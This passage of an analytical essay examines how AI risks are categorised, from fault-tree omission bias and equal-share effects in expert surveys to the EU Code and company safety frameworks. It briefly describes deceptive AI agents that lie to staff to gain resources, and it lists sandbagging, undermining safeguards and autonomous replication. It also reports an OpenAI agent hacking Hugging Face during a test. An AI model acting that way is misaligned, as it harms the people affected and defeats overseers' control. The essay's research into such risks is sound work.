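Experience seems to have helped the mechanics allow for the omissions a good deal. Mechanics who saw the full tree gave 6 per cent to "all other problems", so those with the pruned tree made about 41 per cent of the necessary increase. Students with the same pruned tree made only 16 per cent of theirs. Slovic and colleagues understate this difference when they call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, although the groups of mechanics were very small.

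The probability that should have gone to "all other problems" went to the causes still on the list. The battery's share rose from 26 to 43 per cent when the starting system, ignition and mischief were left off. But the students still gave the battery about half of the total they assigned to the three remaining named causes, just as the full-tree group had. A short list may therefore distort comparisons between the listed causes less than comparisons between those causes and everything else. The mechanics' answers fit this pattern less well, because the fuel system's share grew proportionally much more than the battery's.

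In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. Omitting causes can therefore lower people's estimates of the total danger as well as change how they divide it among causes.

An AI survey could have the same problem if its only categories were "deceptive AI agents", "attacks with weapons" and "all other causes". Cases C, D and E would all fall under the last category. If respondents behaved like the students, they would give too little probability to those three cases combined and too much to the two named dangers.

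The "should" in the table is based on another group's answers, because the experiment did not include a count of real breakdowns. The full tree might itself have misled people, and a longer one might have produced different answers again. The experiment shows that people who knew about the same things gave incompatible estimates because they saw different lists.

Experts also leave branches out of real safety analyses. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. The cables controlling the plant's safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five cooling systems. An analyst could have listed every cooling system and still missed this danger, because it came from the cable layout they shared.

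### Why people underrate "everything else"

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations of pruning bias. The first was availability, the tendency to judge something likely when examples come easily to mind. "Ignition system" may remind a driver of a particular cold morning, whereas "all other problems" brings back nothing specific. The second was ambiguity about where a cause belongs. If the branch for the starting system is missing, a driver may count a faulty connection to the starter motor as a battery problem instead of moving it to "all other problems". The third was credibility, since people might assume that a competent designer would have listed every important cause.

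Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was and examined separately how people thought of causes and how they sorted them into categories. They found that availability was a broad source of error and that ambiguity caused further error wherever the designers could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the error, even though people had clear expectations of what a credible tree looked like.

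Ambiguity is probably a bigger problem with AI risks than with cars. Suppose a survey drops "gradual disempowerment" and keeps "loss of control". Some respondents will now count Case C under "loss of control", because they use the term broadly. Their estimate for loss of control will rise even though they have forgotten nothing, and a reader who uses the term narrowly will misunderstand the result. The survey's designers would have to ask respondents what they counted to find out whether this had happened.

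Having people think of more causes before they estimate may make them less likely to underrate causes that don't come to mind, but it can also backfire. Dubé-Rioux and Russo found pruning bias in managers in 1988 and reported that this remedy reduced it. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), however, people who had to produce more reasons for a failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who had to produce fewer. They apparently took the difficulty of producing many reasons as a sign that few other causes existed.

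Further experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* suggest that people who knew little about the subject judged by how easily reasons came to mind, while people who knew more judged by the reasons themselves. Asking for more causes should therefore work better with AI specialists than with the general public, provided the specialists stay within their own subject. Knowledge also made people more accurate when branches were missing from the tree, but even the more knowledgeable did not fully correct for the omissions.

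### The pull towards equal shares

If ten people enter a competition and you know nothing about any of them, it is reasonable to give each a one-in-ten chance of winning. Psychologists call this starting point an ignorance prior. But it depends on how you divide the possibilities. If you consider only whether Maria, one of the ten, will win or lose, equal shares would give her a one-in-two chance.

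Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's estimates lean towards equal probabilities for every category, even when they know something about the subject. They suggest that people typically start with equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. Two of their five studies found the effect with separate events and with continuous quantities, and two more found that it shrank as people knew more about the subject. The fifth found it among leading experts in decision analysis, who help others put probabilities on uncertain events, so skill with probability does not seem to be enough to prevent it.

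Fox and Clemen also connect their finding to the fault trees. Cutting a tree from seven branches to four raises each branch's equal share from 14 to 25 per cent, so a pull towards equal shares could explain some of the increase in the probabilities people gave the remaining branches. They argue that availability, ambiguity and people's guesses about what the experimenter wants cannot fully explain partition dependence.

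A recent replication of related work had mixed results. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four studies that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003, fixing their methods and criteria for success in advance. The original studies used students, while the replication used 603 American adults. In these studies, the wording of a question, instead of a printed list, suggests how to divide the possibilities. For example, asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two outcomes, yes and no, while asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day.

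The median answer to that question was 24 per cent with the yes-or-no wording and 15 per cent with the seven-day wording. When the event covered five of the seven days, an equal split among the days would give it 71 per cent, and the seven-day wording raised the median from 60 to 71 per cent. The effect also appeared when people had some relevant information. After people read part of a recommendation letter, they estimated the applicant's chance of getting a job, and wording that suggested ten possibilities lowered the median from 70 to 50 per cent.

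Other results were weaker. A question about sport produced a difference on one statistical test but not on another, and a question about which of 30 shares would rise most produced no clear difference. The wording also did not affect people's choices in the replication, where 21 per cent took a risky bet when the wording suggested two outcomes and 24 per cent when it suggested many. In the original study, the figures were 23 and 11 per cent. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, which is fair for estimates. But the result for choices is a reason not to assume that a funder whose estimates shift with the wording will also spend money differently.

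### The formula and an example

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model the pull towards equal shares as a mixture of two things: a person's underlying support for an event and a prior belief that all the categories are equally likely. A simple version is:

judged probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × q

Here n is the number of categories, q is the probability that matches the person's underlying belief, and w is the strength of the pull. If w is 0, the list has no effect. If w is 1, the person ignores what she knows and gives every category the same probability.

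Suppose, for illustration, that an expert believes loss of control makes up 60 per cent of catastrophic AI risk (q = 0.6), and that her answer gives a weight of w = 0.4 to an equal split across the listed categories. Her belief contributes (1 − 0.4) × 0.6 = 0.36 to the answer whatever the list looks like, and the list determines the rest. If the list divides loss of control into several categories, each one receives its own equal share, and she adds them up.

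| The list she sees | Calculation | Her answer for loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, and everything else | 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.36 | 56% |
| Loss of control, and five other categories | 0.4 × 1/6 + 0.36 | About 43% |
| Five kinds of loss of control, and everything else | 0.4 × 5/6 + 0.36 | About 69% |
| Three kinds of loss of control, and two other categories | 0.4 × 3/5 + 0.36 | 60% |

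The expert's belief is the same in every row, but her answer ranges from 43 to 69 per cent. Both extremes come from lists of six categories, so the length of a list matters less than which risks it splits into separate categories. A researcher who specialises in loss of control might well list sudden, gradual and deceptive kinds separately and group war, terrorism and coups under "other". His list would make his own subject look more important, even if he didn't intend it to.

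The last list gives the right answer because three of its five categories, or 60 per cent, fall under loss of control, which matches her belief. But nobody can design such a list without already knowing what the expert believes, which is what the survey is meant to measure.

Despite the pull towards equal shares, a short list sometimes gives an estimate closer to what the expert believes. In the example, the list of two gives 56 per cent, which is closer to her belief than the 43 per cent from a list with five other categories. If she believed that loss of control was only 20 per cent of the risk, the list of two would give 32 per cent and the longer list about 19, so the longer list would be more accurate. Someone who thinks that one danger dominates may therefore be right to complain that a long list understates it.

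Long lists also inflate estimates of very unlikely dangers. Yampolskiy's grid has eight pathways to dangerous AI, including a signal from space. If someone thought that one in a thousand dangerous systems would arise that way, the formula with w = 0.4 would give about 5 per cent, some fifty times too high. Few people would say 5 per cent, because such a far-fetched pathway is easy to dismiss. With less familiar risks, such as several AI agents colluding, respondents may have less reason to move far from an equal share.

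### Which effect is larger

One can use the formula to check how much of the error in the fault-tree experiment came from the pull towards equal shares. Under the formula, every category gets at least w/n, its part of the equal split. Students who saw all seven branches gave mischief 5.1 per cent, so their w was at most 7 × 0.051, or about 0.36. Mechanics gave mischief 2.5 per cent, so theirs was at most about 0.18.

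Pruning the tree merged four of the seven categories into one, leaving four. This lowered the merged categories' combined equal share from 4/7 to 1/4, a drop of 32 percentage points. The formula multiplies that drop by w, so the pull toward equal shares could have lowered the students' estimate by at most 11 or 12 points and the mechanics' by at most 6. The actual shortfalls were 33 and 38 points for the two student groups and 23 for the mechanics. At least two-thirds of the error must have come from something else, most likely people's failure to think of causes they could not see.

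This calculation assumes that w is the same for both trees, and it relies on averages from small groups. Still, it suggests that omitting a serious danger from a list distorts risk estimates more than including too many categories does, and that w = 0.4 is too high for people who know their subject. With the mechanics' maximum, the gap between the list of two and the list with five other categories shrinks from 13 points to about 6.

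Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch more important when it was shown as two separate branches, but that adding detail to branches, or to the whole tree, had only small effects. A survey could therefore keep a few main headings and describe specific dangers under each, which would remind people of those dangers without making each one a separate category. The seven domains in the taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues would work well as headings. Asking experts to divide 100 points among all 24 sub-domains would be riskier, because to the extent that experts spread points evenly, domains with more sub-domains would get more points.

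Another option is to correct the answers afterwards. Clemen and Ulu propose a simple method based on a property of their model and report preliminary evidence that it works. The formula shows how such a correction can work. Suppose an expert with w = 0.4 believes that loss of control makes up 60 per cent of the risk and misuse 30 per cent, and a survey asks her separate yes-or-no questions. The formula predicts that she will say 56 per cent for loss of control, 38 for misuse, and 74 for "either loss of control or misuse". Her direct answers make loss of control look about one and a half times as likely as misuse. But each answer contains the same 20 points from the equal split, and subtracting one answer from another removes them. Subtracting misuse from the combined answer leaves 36 points for loss of control, and subtracting loss of control leaves 18 for misuse, which matches the two-to-one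 ratio in her beliefs. This works only if she answers each question independently and doesn't adjust her answers to make them add up.

### From cars to AI experts

These experiments concerned cars, weather, job applicants and similar subjects, and AI experts might do better or worse. Mechanics see cars every week that won't start and find out why, but AI researchers have never seen an AI catastrophe. Since both effects shrink with knowledge of the subject, this lack of experience is a reason to expect larger errors about AI. An expert may also know how companies train models without knowing how quickly ministries come to depend on them, and so may be well protected against these errors in Case B but hardly at all in Case C.

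On the other hand, someone who has spent years studying AI-enabled coups is unlikely to forget them because a survey leaves them out. Experts may also rely on their own list of dangers and pay little attention to the survey's. That would protect them from the survey's omissions but not from gaps in their own list. If most people in a field have learned to divide the danger into misuse and misalignment, they may all underrate the risks it leaves out, and their agreement would look like evidence that their estimates are right.

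The format of the question also matters. Fox and Clemen studied categories that do not overlap and that together cover every possibility. AI categories often do overlap, and if respondents may count one scenario in two of them, the formula no longer applies directly. When a survey asks people to rate the severity of each risk separately, they have no total to divide, so a high rating for one risk does not force them to lower another. They may still overlook risks that the survey omits. These effects may have influenced the MIT survey of AI experts, but no one could tell from its results alone whether a different list would have changed them.

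The experiments also do not apply directly to Carlsmith's estimate for power-seeking AI, because he multiplied the probabilities of six premises instead of dividing a total among causes. His method is sensitive instead to the number of steps in the argument. If a cautious person never gives any step more than 90 per cent, a three-step argument can reach at most 73 per cent, and the same argument divided into ten steps can reach at most 35 per cent. Adding steps can therefore lower the estimate, which is the opposite of what tends to happen when a danger is divided into more categories.

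Researchers could measure how a survey's list of categories affects its results by randomly assigning experts to different versions. One group would see "loss of control" and "everything else", another would see "everything else" split into five categories, and a third would see "loss of control" split into five. If all three groups gave loss of control about the same share, the researchers could stop worrying about the list. If the answers differed as much as they do in the illustrative example, the researchers would have to publish the range, because no single figure would represent what the experts believe.

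## Setting priorities and writing safety rules

A funder could not set priorities from the size of each risk alone, even with perfect estimates, because a large risk that nobody can reduce may deserve less money than a small one with a cheap remedy. Supporters of a single concept expect one remedy to reduce several risks together, which could make it better value, depending on how much it reduces each risk.

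### When a shared remedy beats a specific one

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose there is a 6 per cent chance of a catastrophe that begins with a deceptive AI agent, as in Case B, and a 4 per cent chance of one that begins with someone using obedient AI to seize power, as in Case D. Assume that at most one of them will happen, so the chance of either is 10 per cent.

A funder might have to choose between independent monitoring of what AI systems do and a better test for hidden goals. Monitoring would help against both rogue agents and human plotters, since both have to use computers for things nobody authorised. The test would help only against deceptive agents.

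| Measure | Points removed from the 6% risk | Points removed from the 4% risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring that cuts both risks by 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| A test that cuts the first risk by 40% | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| A test that cuts the first risk by 30% | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

The monitoring is better than the weaker test but worse than the stronger one. A test that cut its risk by exactly a third would be as good as the monitoring, because a third of 6 is 2.

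The figures in the table are for monitoring that works on every coup. If the plotters run the company in half of the cases and can switch the monitoring off, it removes only 0.4 points from the second risk and 1.6 in total, so even the weaker test is a better choice. Monitoring beats the weaker test only if it works on more than three-quarters of the coups. The funder therefore needs to know how much of each danger the remedy would work on, and a shared name for the two dangers doesn't provide that information.

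The right choice also changes as work proceeds. Once the funder has paid for the stronger test, the first risk falls to 3.6 per cent, and adding the monitoring would remove 1.52 points instead of 2.0. The choice also depends on cost. If the monitoring cost twice as much as the weaker test, spending the same amount on each would remove 1.0 point through monitoring and 1.8 through the test.

A shared concept is most useful when a remedy for one danger makes another worse. Suppose that training AI systems to obey their operators more reliably cuts the first risk by 40 per cent, or 2.4 points, but raises the second from 4 to 5.5 per cent because plotters can now rely on the systems. The net gain is only 0.9 points. A team that studied only deceptive agents would report a gain of 2.4 points and recommend the training over the monitoring. A shared concept might prevent this mistake, but a list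 of both dangers would work just as well if somebody checked each remedy against the whole list.

Chin's dimensions point to shared remedies and his pathways point to specific ones, and he treats the two as complementary. The example supports him, because a funder who looked for only one kind of remedy would have had nothing to compare it with.

### Asking 272 experts

The calculation needs probabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to supply them for the 24 sub-domains of the MIT repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

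Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they thought the harm would be over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy around the world.

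The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5.

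| Risk | Average severity | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (races between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

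With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralisation of power. All 24 risks stayed above 5 per cent.

These figures are easy to misread because "catastrophic" covers very different harms. An expert who expected $100 billion in fraud losses and one who expected a pandemic with a million deaths would both have put points in the top level. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year. They acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different routes to catastrophe in mind. The 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities may therefore combine estimates of several kinds of harm, and is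 not the chance that such AI will kill a million people.

The estimates may also be too high. The experts specialise in AI risk, some nominated themselves, and each rated the risks in their own field. Research on long-range forecasting has found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters do. Dividing points among five levels may raise the estimates further, since people who lean towards equal shares will move every risk's chance of catastrophe towards 20 per cent. Saeri and colleagues reply that their averages were within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms. That standard is loose, because an expert estimate of 20 per cent would meet it even if the true figure were 2 per cent.

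### Eighteen risks above the line

Three-quarters of the listed risks pass the threshold, so it is a poor way to choose between them. It does show that the experts saw few risks as negligible, which matters to anyone deciding whether to act at all. On the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team writes that most established frameworks for governing risk would consider a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" and require mitigation. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. Ten per cent over five years is about 2 per cent a year, or 200 times that limit. The two figures measure different harms, but the gap is so large that there would be reason for concern even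 if the experts' estimates were far off.

But knowing that 18 risks are intolerable does little to help a minister who can fund only three programmes. Raising the threshold to 20 per cent would leave only two of the five risks in the table: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. That selection would be uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals for both run from below 17 per cent to above 26 per cent. The average severity scores are no more useful, because first and fifth place differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale.

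In the experts' estimates, mitigation lowered the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, but from centralisation of power by only about two-fifths. This might mean that the experts think ordinary policies work better against races than against concentrated power. That interpretation calls for caution because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the mitigations brief, so different experts may have imagined different policies. They also warn that large risks have more room to fall, but that cannot explain this difference, because centralisation of power started out as the larger risk.

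The researchers also showed the experts all 24 risks and asked each to choose up to three that worried them most. If every expert had chosen three and the choices had been spread evenly, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5 per cent of the experts. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5 and disinformation and influence with 22.1. No risk came close to a majority. The order also differed from the severity ranking. For example, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been considering things the severity scale missed, or reacting to prominent risks outside their own fields.

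None of these questions covers what a measure would cost or how well it would work, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The study offers estimates like the 6 and 4 per cent in the earlier example, but it doesn't estimate whether a remedy would cut a risk by 20, 30 or 40 per cent.

Saeri and colleagues' analysis supports looking for shared remedies within groups of risks, but gives little reason to expect one remedy for all 24. Experts assigned the most responsibility for nearly every risk to developers of general-purpose AI and to those who govern it, such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues argue that the same model can enable cyberattacks, produce disinformation and speed up weapons development, so safeguards built into the model could reduce many risks at once. But they do not expect such safeguards to solve problems like inequality and centralised power,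 which they attribute to market structure and would address with competition policy and worker protections.

### Why the percentages cannot be added up

The probabilities of 18 risks at 10 per cent each cannot simply be added to find the chance of at least one catastrophe, because one catastrophe can fall under several headings. The total would be 180 per cent, which is impossible for a probability. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If they were all different names for the same event, it would be 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues say that they did not assess this combined probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

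Some of the overlap comes from how the categories are defined. The dangerous capabilities category includes the ability to develop weapons, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned AI or a malfunction. The weapons and cyberattacks category covers people who use AI to cause mass harm. Saeri and colleagues agree that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, so Case A could contribute to the two highest percentages in the table.

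Competitive dynamics overlap with other categories in a different way, because a race usually contributes to some further harm. If one of two racing companies releases a badly tested agent that escapes its developers' control, an expert could count the disaster under competitive dynamics, misalignment or dangerous capabilities. A government that funded the top three items on the list as if they were separate problems might pay three teams to work on the same scenario.

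The study describes its categories inconsistently. According to the supplement, the taxonomy was designed to be mutually exclusive and to cover every risk, because the experts needed clearly distinct risks to rate. In the main text, Saeri and colleagues write that Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the single most relevant category rather than treating the categories as mutually exclusive. The main text's account is more convincing, given the bioweapon example.

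Saeri and colleagues defend the list as the most comprehensive synthesis available when they designed the study. They say a finer division would have made the survey too long, because the experts already had to rate risks under two scenarios and judge the vulnerability of many groups and industries. Few earlier surveys had compared different AI risks. The researchers describe 10 per cent as a reference level for comparing the risks, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it.

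This is a good reason to have 24 categories instead of 100, but a weaker reason to let them overlap, because merging dangerous capabilities with weapons and cyberattacks would have shortened the survey. But merging them would also have hidden the difference between a capable model and a person who misuses it, which affects who should act. A future survey could keep both categories and have respondents first estimate the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030, then estimate what share of it involves each risk, allowing the shares to overlap. That would show how much of the danger the two categories have in common.

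### Four named risks in the EU Code

People who write safety rules have to address overlaps and gaps directly, because a company needs to know what it has to test. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, from July 2025, applies to providers of the most advanced models, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the chairs who led the chapter's drafting.

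CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the procedure. Providers must assess four risks in every case: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and threats from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, estimate how likely and severe each risk is, and decide whether it is acceptable. They must reduce any unacceptable risk and repeat the assessment until the risk is acceptable.

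According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), providers find the other risks by compiling a list from five broad types of harm: harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples range from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. Providers then write scenarios showing how each systemic risk on their list could come about. Chin adds that the Code directs attention to features such as whether a risk is fast-moving, hard to reverse, or likely to set off further harms.

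The drafters have therefore combined several approaches that theorists present as rivals. The four named risks are categories, the features resemble axes, and the scenarios are threat models. Loss of control, which some people propose as the unifying concept, is only one of the four risks. CBRN threats are defined by a kind of weapon, manipulation by a mechanism, and loss of control by a relation between people and machines. This inconsistency does little harm in a rule that requires companies to examine all four risks, though it would be untidy in a theory. The main drawback is that somebody may examine the same danger twice, such as a deceptive agent that manipulates its developers, which belongs under both manipulation and loss of control.

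Case A falls under CBRN threats and Case B under loss of control. Case C might also count as loss of control, but a provider could reasonably take that term to mean a model that escapes correction. Case C would then depend on the search for other risks, which would cover it as harm to society as a whole. Case D depends on the same search, as harm to public security or democratic processes. The chapter may not cover Case E, because *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies only to general-purpose models, and the tool that searches satellite images could be a specialised one.

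The open search is a sensible way to catch omitted risks, but the company that decides which extra risks to list would also have to pay for the extra tests. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may exploit definitions and thresholds to reduce their regulatory burden. They also cite a warning that taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness. A provider that has spent months on the four named risks may feel that the work is done. A regulator will also notice a missing cyber test much more easily than a failure to consider ministries handing over their decisions to AI. Making the four tests compulsory guarantees a minimum, but regulators still have to check how seriously companies look for other risks.

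### Categories for evidence and categories for action

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is instead meant to summarise what scientists know. Its three categories (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) sort dangers mainly by how they arise. Case A is malicious use, Case B is a malfunction, and Case C is systemic. Case D is malicious use if the group intends harm, although the group's power over everyone else would also be a systemic concern. Case E is also hard to place, because governments use the tool as intended and the danger comes from how it changes relations between them.

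A reader of such a survey loses little when a case fits two categories, because Bengio and colleagues can discuss it under one and mention it under the other. No company has to run a test because of how the survey classifies a risk. Decisions about scope matter more, because the survey does not summarize the evidence on subjects it leaves out. The 2026 edition left bias, privacy and copyright to other bodies, but providers following the EU Code must still look for risks to fundamental rights. An official who used the survey as a checklist for the Code would miss some of those risks.

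Company safety frameworks affect decisions much more directly, because a category in them can determine whether a company adds safeguards or delays a release. Most companies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs particular safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues note that these thresholds are a proxy for risk, not a direct measure of it. A model that can help design a pathogen crosses the same threshold whether a hundred vetted scientists or a hundred million people can use it.

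They also find that many frameworks concentrate on what models can do and pay less systematic attention to how people deploy them. Two of their examples are OpenAI's 2025 framework and Anthropic's 2025 policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. The main concerns in both included weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. This focus suits Case A, where a laboratory can test whether the model knows enough to help. It is a poor fit for Case C, where the danger comes from how many decisions people give to systems that may be no more capable than those in any office.

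The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the clearest example of how categories lead to safeguards. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability's danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible for OpenAI to track it.

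A second list, of "research categories", contains possible dangers that do not yet meet the criteria. It includes sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), undermining safeguards, and autonomous replication. These behaviours would matter most in Case B, but OpenAI had not yet attached the same thresholds to them. The second list partly addresses the complaint that categories stop people from looking for new dangers. However, it would be hard to move the danger in Case C from that list to the first, because no test of a single model can measure how dependent a country's institutions have become.

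In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. The company had defined the threshold in advance, ran additional tests against it, and had to strengthen its safeguards when Astra met it. Staff would not have known which tests to run from a general commitment to avoid loss of control.

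The choice of category also affects protection against other dangers. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. Those safeguards could miss the agent in Case B, which could get money and computing power by lying to employees, with only ordinary computer skills. Relying on cybersecurity alone makes sense only if a misaligned system has to be good at hacking to do serious damage. A shared concept would help because it would lead the people who write the rules to ask which abilities could give an agent power, and to attach the safeguards to all of them.

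In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting this framework after one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the incident and the early evidence about Astra had made work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent at every stage of training. That concern is wider than hacking ability at the time of release, so OpenAI may not keep the three tracked areas of 2025 in their present form.

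### Persuasion leaves one framework and manipulation enters another

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, introduced in December 2023, included persuasion among the risks it tracked. The company promised to build evaluations for each tracked category and to report the level of risk before and after mitigation. The April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the tracked categories. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key areas of risk.

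OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would still address persuasion in other ways, including through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, such as covert influence operations.

The change matters for testing because a threshold requires the company to measure a model's ability and add safeguards if the result is too high. A rule against political campaigning doesn't require measuring how persuasive the model is, and an investigation usually starts after somebody has misused the product. OpenAI could still run persuasion tests before a release, but under the 2025 framework no result could trigger the High or Critical safeguards.

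The Model Spec is also partly aspirational. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes an October 2026 update that reorganised it around five values, including human agency. Models should help users make their own decisions, which would rule out manipulating them. But OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version. A company can publish such a goal before its models meet it, whereas a safeguard required at a threshold must be in place when the model crosses it.

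In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a capability level for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that November included results for manipulation as well as for weapons and cyberattacks. The new category gave the company a test to run and a level to compare the results with. It remained unclear how well a test with paid volunteers predicts what would happen in an election, where people also hear from friends, newspapers and rival candidates.

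Manipulation returned to OpenAI's published rules in May 2026, when the company released a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, including the EU Code and a Californian law (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework covers the four risks that the Code names: cyber offence, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore had two lists in force, and manipulation was on the one written for regulators.

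The documents show what changed and when, but they offer less evidence about why. OpenAI's criteria suggest that it may have dropped persuasion because the effects are hard to measure and people can change their minds again. But the company could also have written the criteria to justify a removal it had already decided on. The revision by itself is not evidence that OpenAI wanted to avoid tests that could delay its products, since the company kept strict thresholds for cybersecurity and later placed its own model above one of them.

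OpenAI said that it wrote its 2026 document with the EU Code in mind, so the Code very probably explains why the document includes manipulation. Google DeepMind added its manipulation category about two months after the Code's final text appeared. The Code may have prompted that addition too, but the company's researchers may have been working on manipulation anyway. Either way, a company that follows the Code has to assess manipulation even if its own criteria would have excluded it.

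## Explaining AI risk to the public and across research communities

The communication argument for a single concept is that voters and most politicians will hear only a sentence or two about AI risk, whereas each AI company has someone whose job is to read the EU Code and work through its four named risks. One idea is easier to remember and repeat accurately than 24 sub-domains. It can also suggest what to do. A politician who hears "keep AI under human control" knows roughly what a voter wants, but one who hears "classify risks by entity, intent and timing" does not. If people with different worries can all sign a statement about one idea, governments will find it harder to dismiss them as a small group.

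A statement that describes precisely how AI would cause a catastrophe gives people something to act on, but anyone who expects a different catastrophe will hesitate to sign it. A vaguer statement attracts more signatures because each signatory can have a different danger in mind.

### Three public statements

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and business leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

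In October 2025, the non-profit Future of Life Institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports, the ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. More than 800 prominent people had signed by the day of its release, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

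All 1,134 people who signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day worked at companies building the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The letter opens with the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, and the difficulty of predicting how much faster AI would then progress. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, called it the most important open letter in years and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it.

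| Statement | What it names as the danger | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS, May 2023 | Extinction, which is an outcome | That the world treat the risk as a priority |
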